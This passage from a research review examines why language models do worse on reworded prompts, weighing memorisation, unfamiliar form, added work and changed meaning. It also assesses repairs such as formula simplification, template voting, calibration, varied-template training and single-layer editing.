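Accuracy fell by about half when the pattern belonged to another subject, although the models had seen that pattern often in training. A pattern can therefore be familiar in general but unfamiliar for a particular subject. Neither perplexity nor word frequency measures this directly. Replacing words with their opposites made little difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. In the team's example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?"

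Putting a familiar subject in new grammar lowered accuracy by 40 points in the small model and 10 in the large one, while synonyms lowered it by at most 2. We can't conclude that grammar matters more than vocabulary for models in general, because the team had trained these models to associate each subject with one pattern, and that association is much looser in natural text.

The training sentences were also deliberately vague. In a typical one, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country. This wording leaves unclear which fact the sentence is about, so the grammatical pattern was one of the few clues. A model that relies on the pattern in this setting has learned something useful, and a sentence that uses another subject's pattern may be ambiguous even to a careful reader.

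Results on existing tasks were mixed. On labeling tweets as positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% to 48% when the prompt used another subject's pattern. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model, fell only from 84% to 81%.

### Remembered solutions in program repair

A model may also do worse on variants because it has memorized the answer to the original. This differs from the familiarity hypothesis because the variant can be phrased in a common way, as long as it looks different enough from the memorized text.

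De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested this with bugs in Java programs. They rewrote each faulty function using up to nine transformations that didn't change what it did, such as renaming variables, turning one kind of loop into another and swapping the two branches of a condition. People in an earlier study had rated these transformations as natural. Seven models tried to repair the original and the rewritten function ten times each. An attempt succeeded if at least one of the proposed repairs passed all the program's tests.

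Defects4J, the older of the two benchmarks, contains well-known bugs that are probably in the models' training text. The table includes only bugs that a model repaired at least once in their original form.

| Model | Bugs | Success on originals | Success on rewritten bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% |
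| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% |

Choosing the bugs this way exaggerates the losses, especially for weak models. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of repairing each bug on any attempt, and rewriting the bug makes no difference. The model will repair about 46% of the bugs at least once in ten attempts, and its average success rate on those will be 13%. On new attempts at the same bugs, the rate will fall back to 6%. This effect could explain StarCoder2's entire loss. The bias is much smaller for models that usually succeed, and some individual failures are too extreme to be due to chance. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired one bug in all ten attempts on the original and in none after the rewriting.

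GitBug-Java, the newer benchmark, contains bugs from January to October 2023, shortly before the training data of the three models tested on it ends. Copies had less time to spread, so the models are less likely to remember the repairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 68.1% to 68.4% and GPT-4o from 50.6% to 52.4%, while GPT-4o mini fell from 55.3% to 46.7%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The two strongest models did not decline, which fits the memory explanation, but the comparison includes only 37 bugs for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o.

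#### What the correlation can show

De Koning and colleagues also checked whether models' success fell more after rewriting when they found the original code more predictable. They could do this only for the four open models, because the companies behind the others don't reveal the necessary probabilities. For each model, they correlated the average negative log probability of the original file with the change in success after rewriting. A positive correlation means larger losses on more predictable code.

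| Model | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.303 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.165 | 0.047 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.218 | 0.049 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.401 | 0.080 |

All four correlations are in the direction expected if memory contributes to the losses, but they are modest. Squaring them suggests that predictability accounts for between 3% and 16% of the variation in losses. They also cover only the more predictable half of the bugs. In the least predictable fifth, losses grew again for every model except Llama. Memory can't easily explain that increase, and De Koning and colleagues suggest that models are less stable on unfamiliar code.

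Nik Khah's results are also a reason for caution about the predictable half. If perplexity is nearly the same whether a model has seen a sentence once or hundreds of times, low perplexity may just mean that the code is simple and conventional. Models probably repair such code more often to begin with, so their repair rate has more room to fall.

The correlation provides little evidence about rare form, because the team measured the probability of the original files, not the rewritten ones. A direct test of the familiarity hypothesis would relate each loss to the rise in perplexity caused by the rewriting. Ideally, it would measure perplexity on the changed tokens separately, as *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* does for pairs of nearly identical prompts, because averaging over a long file could hide a large change in one important name.

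The effects of particular transformations also don't fit a simple explanation based on recognition. New names should make a remembered program harder to recognise, but on their own they had a clear effect only for Gemma 2. Replacing a chain of conditions with nested conditions was the change most consistently linked to losses for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Nested conditions are harder to follow, so the added difficulty may have contributed to these losses.

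### Shared words and shared meaning inside the model

Unusual wording would do no harm if a model converted every variant into the same internal representation as the original. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) tests how close models come to this. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers averaged these lists across tokens to get one representation of the whole text at each layer.

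Each test used three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. For example, the original might be "The dog chased the cat", the paraphrase "The cat ran from the dog that was after it", and the distractor "The cat chased the dog". The model passed if its representations of the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to its representation of the distractor.

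The models were Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without training to follow instructions, and two models built specifically to represent meaning. Shared words made representations more similar at every depth, though less so in the later layers. The specialised models almost always passed when the distractor named a different person or place, but often failed when it changed only a colour, a size or who did what to whom.

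Many models did worst around the middle layers. When the team trained simple classifiers on each layer, the middle layers were poor at identifying the original words and no better at tasks that depend on meaning. This is evidence against a gradual shift from words to meaning across the layers, which people who use such representations often assume.

These results suggest how rewording a prompt could affect the answer even if the new version uses only common words. A variant that shares few words with the original may have a different internal representation in the later layers. The number of changed words would then matter in itself, as the distance hypothesis predicts. But the team didn't measure whether models answered the paraphrases correctly, and an average over all tokens may leave out details that the model uses when it writes its reply.

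### Separating the possible causes

None of the four main explanations fits every result. Memory of the original answer can't explain GPT-4's trouble with random multiplications written in alternating capitals. Rare form doesn't explain why, in Sarker and colleagues' study, rewriting formulas did much less harm when a model could copy them into its program than when it had to solve them. Added work doesn't explain why renaming variables made CodeBERT reject pairs of programs it had previously recognised. Altered meaning can't explain errors on formulas that are provably equivalent to the originals, although it remains a serious possibility for reworded questions.

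Rare form probably causes some errors, but the best evidence comes from older models or models trained on artificial text. For rewritten mathematics problems, the evidence better supports the explanation that rewriting adds work. Memorization matters most for famous benchmarks, and even there its effect may be limited, since showing models an original problem with its answer barely helped them on ASyMOB's harder variants.

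Experimenters can test whether memorized answers explain the drop in accuracy by using new problems, such as calculations with random numbers or bugs found after a model's training ended. If rewriting lowers accuracy as much on new problems as on old ones, memorized answers aren't the main cause.

It is easy to change how much work a problem takes while keeping its form familiar. For example, x² + 3x + 2 = 0 and (x + 1)(x + 2) = 0 are both standard ways to write the same equation, but finding x takes more work in the expanded form. Unusual symbols can make an equation look unfamiliar without making it harder to solve. If both kinds of variant were the same syntactic distance from the original prompt, an experimenter could test whether errors increase with the added work or with the unfamiliar form.

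For ordinary language, researchers could check the rewording by having people answer each variant without seeing the original. If people reach a different answer, or can't tell what the question means, the rewording has changed more than the form. Asking annotators whether two questions mean the same thing is a weaker check, because the original can help them make sense of an odd variant.

The most direct way to test familiarity would be to train two copies of the same model on the same problems, one copy with the problems in form A and the other in form B, and then give both copies new problems in both forms. If form B is longer or harder, both copies should do worse on it, but if each copy does better on the form it was trained on, only the training can explain the difference. Janeiro and colleagues came close to this design but reworded only the answer options. To test the effect of distance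 as well, an experimenter could use one form a single step from the original and another five steps away, then check whether training on the five-step form removes its disadvantage.

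## Repair experiments: changing the prompt or the model

A repair can test an explanation of a model's errors as well as make the model more useful. If removing redundant terms from a formula restores accuracy, those terms probably contributed to the errors. The inference is weaker when a repair changes several properties at once, since any of them could be responsible. Some repairs compensate for errors without removing their cause. A user who asks a question in five ways and takes the most common answer may get the right answer more often, but won't learn why some wordings failed.

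### Simplifying the formula

After finding that robustness falls with distance, Sarker and colleagues wrote a program that simplifies the formula in a prompt before the model receives it. They assumed that models handle shorter formulas better. The program applies reductions, which they define as transformations that preserve a formula's meaning and never make it longer. There are nine types for equations and seven for expressions.

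For an equation, the program first moves everything to the left, leaving zero on the right. It then removes operations that cancel, such as adding and subtracting the same number, and repeats this until no rule applies. The table shows the process for a variant of x = a^b, made by adding b to both sides and multiplying both by 7.

| Step | Formula | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Original | x = a^b | 5 |
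| Variant | (x + b)×7 = (a^b + b)×7 | 17 |
| Move everything to the left | (x + b)×7 − (a^b + b)×7 = 0 | 19 |
| Cancel the 7s and open the brackets | x + b − a^b − b = 0 | 11 |
| Cancel b | x − a^b = 0 | 7 |

The first step adds two symbols, so strictly speaking it breaks the paper's definition of a reduction. The program is also given only the variant, so it stops at x − a^b = 0 and doesn't recover x = a^b.

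Across the eight combinations of model and prompting method, average robustness was 54.05% on the variants and 74.42% on their reduced forms. Every combination improved, by 10.63 to 37.55 points. Three did better on the reduced forms than on the originals: CodeLlama by 5.1 points, GPT-4o by 2.73, and GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting by 0.6. The other five did slightly worse.

The differences between reduced and original formulas are too small to mean much. Many variants of a formula reduce to the same short form, so the reduced prompts contain little more than one version of each of the 33 formulas, and each formula accounts for about 3 points. The 20-point rise over the variants is much harder to attribute to chance, especially because all eight combinations improved.

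Reduction also helped against rewriting that used only the most harmful half of the transformation types. At distance 5, it raised the robustness of every model tested and offset o4-mini's small loss.

### Why distance can't be the only cause

The number of errors does not seem to depend only on a formula's distance from the original. Both x + b = a^b + b and x − a^b = 0 are one step from x = a^b, if moving everything to the left counts as one transformation. On average, reduced formulas did about as well as the originals, while variants did clearly worse, even though some reduced formulas also differ from the original.

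The result is clearest for the applied count, because simplifying a variant means applying more transformations to it. In the example, two transformations produced the variant, and the program needed at least three more to produce the reduced formula. Robustness rose by 20 points after simplification, whereas it would have fallen if every transformation made errors more likely.

The evidence for the shortest distance is less direct, because simplifying a formula usually also brings it closer to the original. Simplification may exactly restore an original with zero on the right, such as a×x + b = 0, and the published averages combine such cases with those where the reduced form differs from the original. However, the experiment with harmful transformations supports the same conclusion, because GPT-3.5's robustness varied greatly at equal distances.

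The repair doesn't show that length is the cause either, since it also removes unnecessary algebra and often puts the formula in a more familiar form. For example, GPT-4 got a×x² + b×x = −c wrong, and moving everything to the left makes this equation longer but restores its usual form. If GPT-4 then got it right, the familiar form would explain the improvement. An experimenter could distinguish these effects by testing the first step of the program and the cancelling rules separately.

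### Limits of formula reduction

The reductions largely undo the experiment's own transformations. For example, one transformation adds a number to both sides, and one reduction removes a number that appears on both sides. The results therefore show that the program can reverse this kind of rewriting, but not how well it would simplify formulas people actually write. Rules for cancelling arithmetic would not replace sin²(x) + cos²(x) with 1, and even the algebra library SymPy couldn't simplify some of the expressions in ASyMOB that equal 1.

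Cancelling a factor is also valid only if the factor isn't zero. A shorter formula isn't always easier to solve. For example, x² + 3x + 2 = 0 is shorter than its factored form but takes more work.

Ordinary language has no comparable simplifier, because no short list of rules can identify which parts of a sentence are redundant. Researchers therefore usually have another language model do the rewriting, and that model may change the meaning.

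### Rephrasing word problems

In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) used a language model to simplify the grammar of mathematical word problems. They suspected that models fail when grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, are far apart in a sentence.

The complexity score is based on Dependency Locality Theory, which explains why people find some sentences hard to read. The score has three parts: the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs; how many of these words separate each word from the one it depends on; and how many grammatical expectations a reader has to keep in mind at once. On GSM8K, the questions a model got wrong scored 2.8 to 5.2 points higher on average than those it got right, depending on the model.

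This difference may mostly reflect the length of the questions rather than their grammar. The team divided the second and third parts of the score by measures of the question's size but added the first part in full, so the first part dominates. "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday" gets five points for its nouns, names, numbers and verbs alone. The harder questions may have had three to five more such words, and longer problems often need more calculation.

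The team then tried to repair the errors. For each question a model got wrong, a program found a question with similar grammar that the model had answered correctly. Llama-3-8B reworded the failed question to match that grammar, and the model being tested tried again. The table shows the results on GSM8K.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of failed questions now correct |
|---|---|---|---|
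| Granite-7B | 24.0% | 35.7% | 15% |
| Gemma-7B | 37.8% | 46.0% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 59.7% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 83.3% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% | 88.9% | 28% |

On three other sets of problems, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 15.5 points.

These gains probably overstate the benefit. The team rephrased only the failed questions, so accuracy could rise but not fall. When Faghih and colleagues tested ordinary paraphrases on a small Qwen model, accuracy fell, but counting only the corrected answers would have shown a gain of nearly 8 points. The gains in the table are typically about that size.

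The rewording also changed more than the grammar. One problem told of a girl's birthday and her family's trip to the circus ticket booth before asking for the price of seven tickets. The rewording removed most of this story, cutting the problem from 60 words to 25. But in another case, it did little more than change the tense and turn an "if" clause into a separate sentence, and Qwen's answer still went from wrong to right. Williamson and colleagues checked only ten pairs by hand and found that all ten kept their meaning.

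Llama-3-8B is also much better at these problems than Granite, Gemma or Mistral, so it may have done some of the interpretation for them. A fairer test would rephrase questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly. The team outlined such a test for the most complex quarter of the questions but didn't have time to run it. The test would also need ordinary paraphrases of the same questions, to show whether simpler grammar helps more than other rewording.

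### Combining answers from several templates

Other repairs leave the prompt's content alone and change how people use the model. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several of these repairs on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They varied only template details, such as capital letters, spacing and option labels. They measured sensitivity mainly by the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten templates.

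Template averaging puts the same question to a model in several templates and averages the probabilities the model gives to each answer. *Mind Your Format* (2024) proposed this as a simple remedy and found that it usually raised accuracy and reduced variation, though one poor template could spoil the results from a small set. In the later comparison, averaging significantly reduced the spread for four of the eight models but lowered accuracy.

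A single template can make averaging select the wrong answer. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 with two templates and 0.1 with a third. The average is 0.43, so averaging selects the wrong option, but a majority vote would select the correct one because two of the three templates favour it.

Seleznyov and colleagues tried majority voting on ten tasks with two larger models. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, while accuracy hardly changed. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a combined answer varies less than a single one.

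Voting needs no training, so a user can apply it to any new wording, but each version of the prompt requires another run of the model. The model stays just as sensitive to wording. Voting is also unlikely to help when a model fails on most versions of a prompt, as GPT-3.5 did on equations five steps from the original.

Batch calibration did better than averaging. It reduced the spread for six of the eight models and raised accuracy for all of them. It calculates the average log probability that the model gives to each option across many questions, then subtracts this average from the option's score on each question. If a template makes the model favour option A whatever the question, the subtraction removes that advantage. The method's success suggests that some errors come from a general preference for certain options rather than from misunderstanding the question. But calibration assumes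 that the correct answers are distributed fairly evenly across the options, and its performance fell more than any other method's when 90% of the questions had the same answer.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* when a fixed correction can work. It helps if changing the prompt shifts the model's scores in the same direction for most questions, but it can't help if the change pushes the scores for both answers towards the point where the decision flips, because correcting one would make the other worse. They fitted their corrections on one set of templates and tested them on another, so the improvements they report carry over to new templates, at least those with similar format changes.

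### Training on variants

If unfamiliar wording causes errors, training a model on many wordings should reduce them. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this with LoRA, a form of training that uses little compute and adds a small number of adjustable parameters to a model. Training on varied templates raised accuracy, but it significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across templates for only one of the eight models and increased it for another. Results changed little when the models were tested on new combinations of familiar format details, though training had produced little gain in robustness that could have been lost. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the models before LoRA training.

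Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested more substantial rewordings on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task. They scored performance from 0 to 1 by how closely a reply matched the expected text.

Training on several templates generally improved performance. Compared with training on one template per dataset, the best form of training on several raised the score on each task's worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B. Longer training on one template didn't match these results, so the variety of templates mattered, not just the amount of training. But the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance, and some of the methods lowered the worst result for Llama-3.1-8B.

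The most reliable method used only one template in each batch, a group of examples that training combines into a single update. Sadrieh and Štefánik calculated the updates separately for each template and found that they conflicted in direction for 57–64% of the parameters. These updates partly cancel out when all the templates for an example are in one batch. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested keeping only the updates that agree with the majority direction for each parameter. In models where training could change every parameter, this nearly halved the variation between templates on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy.

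Two more elaborate methods add an explicit reward for treating equivalent prompts alike, but the benefit mostly failed to carry over. One, CoIN, trains a model to give equivalent prompts similar internal representations. This worked when the text included the answer, as it does during training, but the advantage almost disappeared when the model had only the prompt.

Training on one wording doesn't reliably protect a model against others. In *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025), models had to identify the type of data in each column of a table. Models trained on one prompt template did worse on two others, but training on several templates narrowed the gap. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a small code model trained on one kind of altered prompt. The model solved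 16.3% of problems altered in that way, and 17.3% and 18.1% of problems altered in two other ways.

These experiments measure neither the number of rewriting steps nor syntactic distance. An experimenter could test whether training helps at larger distances by training a model on formulas one or two addition or subtraction steps from the original, then testing it on formulas five steps away. A separate test with multiplication and division would show whether any benefit extends to new types of transformation.

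### Editing a single layer

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, tried to repair a model by changing one of its layers. In one example, CodeLlama correctly wrote a function for the remainder when 2^n is divided by p. With "modulo" and "numerics" misspelled in the prompt, it wrote a function that used n×2 instead of 2^n.

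CREME starts from one original prompt and one altered version. While the model processes the altered prompt, CREME replaces the internal representation at one layer with the representation from the original prompt, then lets the model finish. Repeating this for each layer shows at which layer the replacement restores the most correct programs. CREME then adjusts part of that layer so that the altered prompt produces nearly the same representation as the original, while changing the original's representation as little as possible.

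The team edited a model using a single pair of prompts, then tested it on other programming problems whose prompts had the same type of alteration. The table shows the share of correct programs for prompts with missing and mistyped letters.

| Model and benchmark | Original prompts | Altered prompts | Altered prompts after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | 60.0% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
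| CodeLlama, MBPP | 68.8% | 20.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval | 73.9% | 30.0% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP | 78.0% | 19.0% | 39.6% |

Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 63% on altered prompts, but this is relative to the low scores before editing. In the table, editing closed 22% to 35% of the gap between altered and original prompts. Accuracy on unaltered prompts stayed within one percentage point of its value before editing.

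The losses before editing are also larger than usual, because the team kept only prompts whose success rate had dropped by at least 30 points. Some of those drops were probably bad luck and would have shrunk in a new run without any repair. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since another editing method recovered only about 5% of the lost accuracy on average in the same comparison, while CREME recovered 37%.

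Across 20 types of alteration, CREME recovered an average of about 30% of the loss on new prompts with the same type of alteration. It recovered the least, 16%, on rephrased sentences. The team didn't test whether an edit made for one type of alteration also helps with another.

Replacing a layer's representation tests cause more directly than most repairs do, because the prompt stays the same and only the model's internal state changes. But the results don't show that sensitivity to wording comes from one particular layer, since editing a randomly chosen middle layer instead kept about 80% of the repair's benefit.
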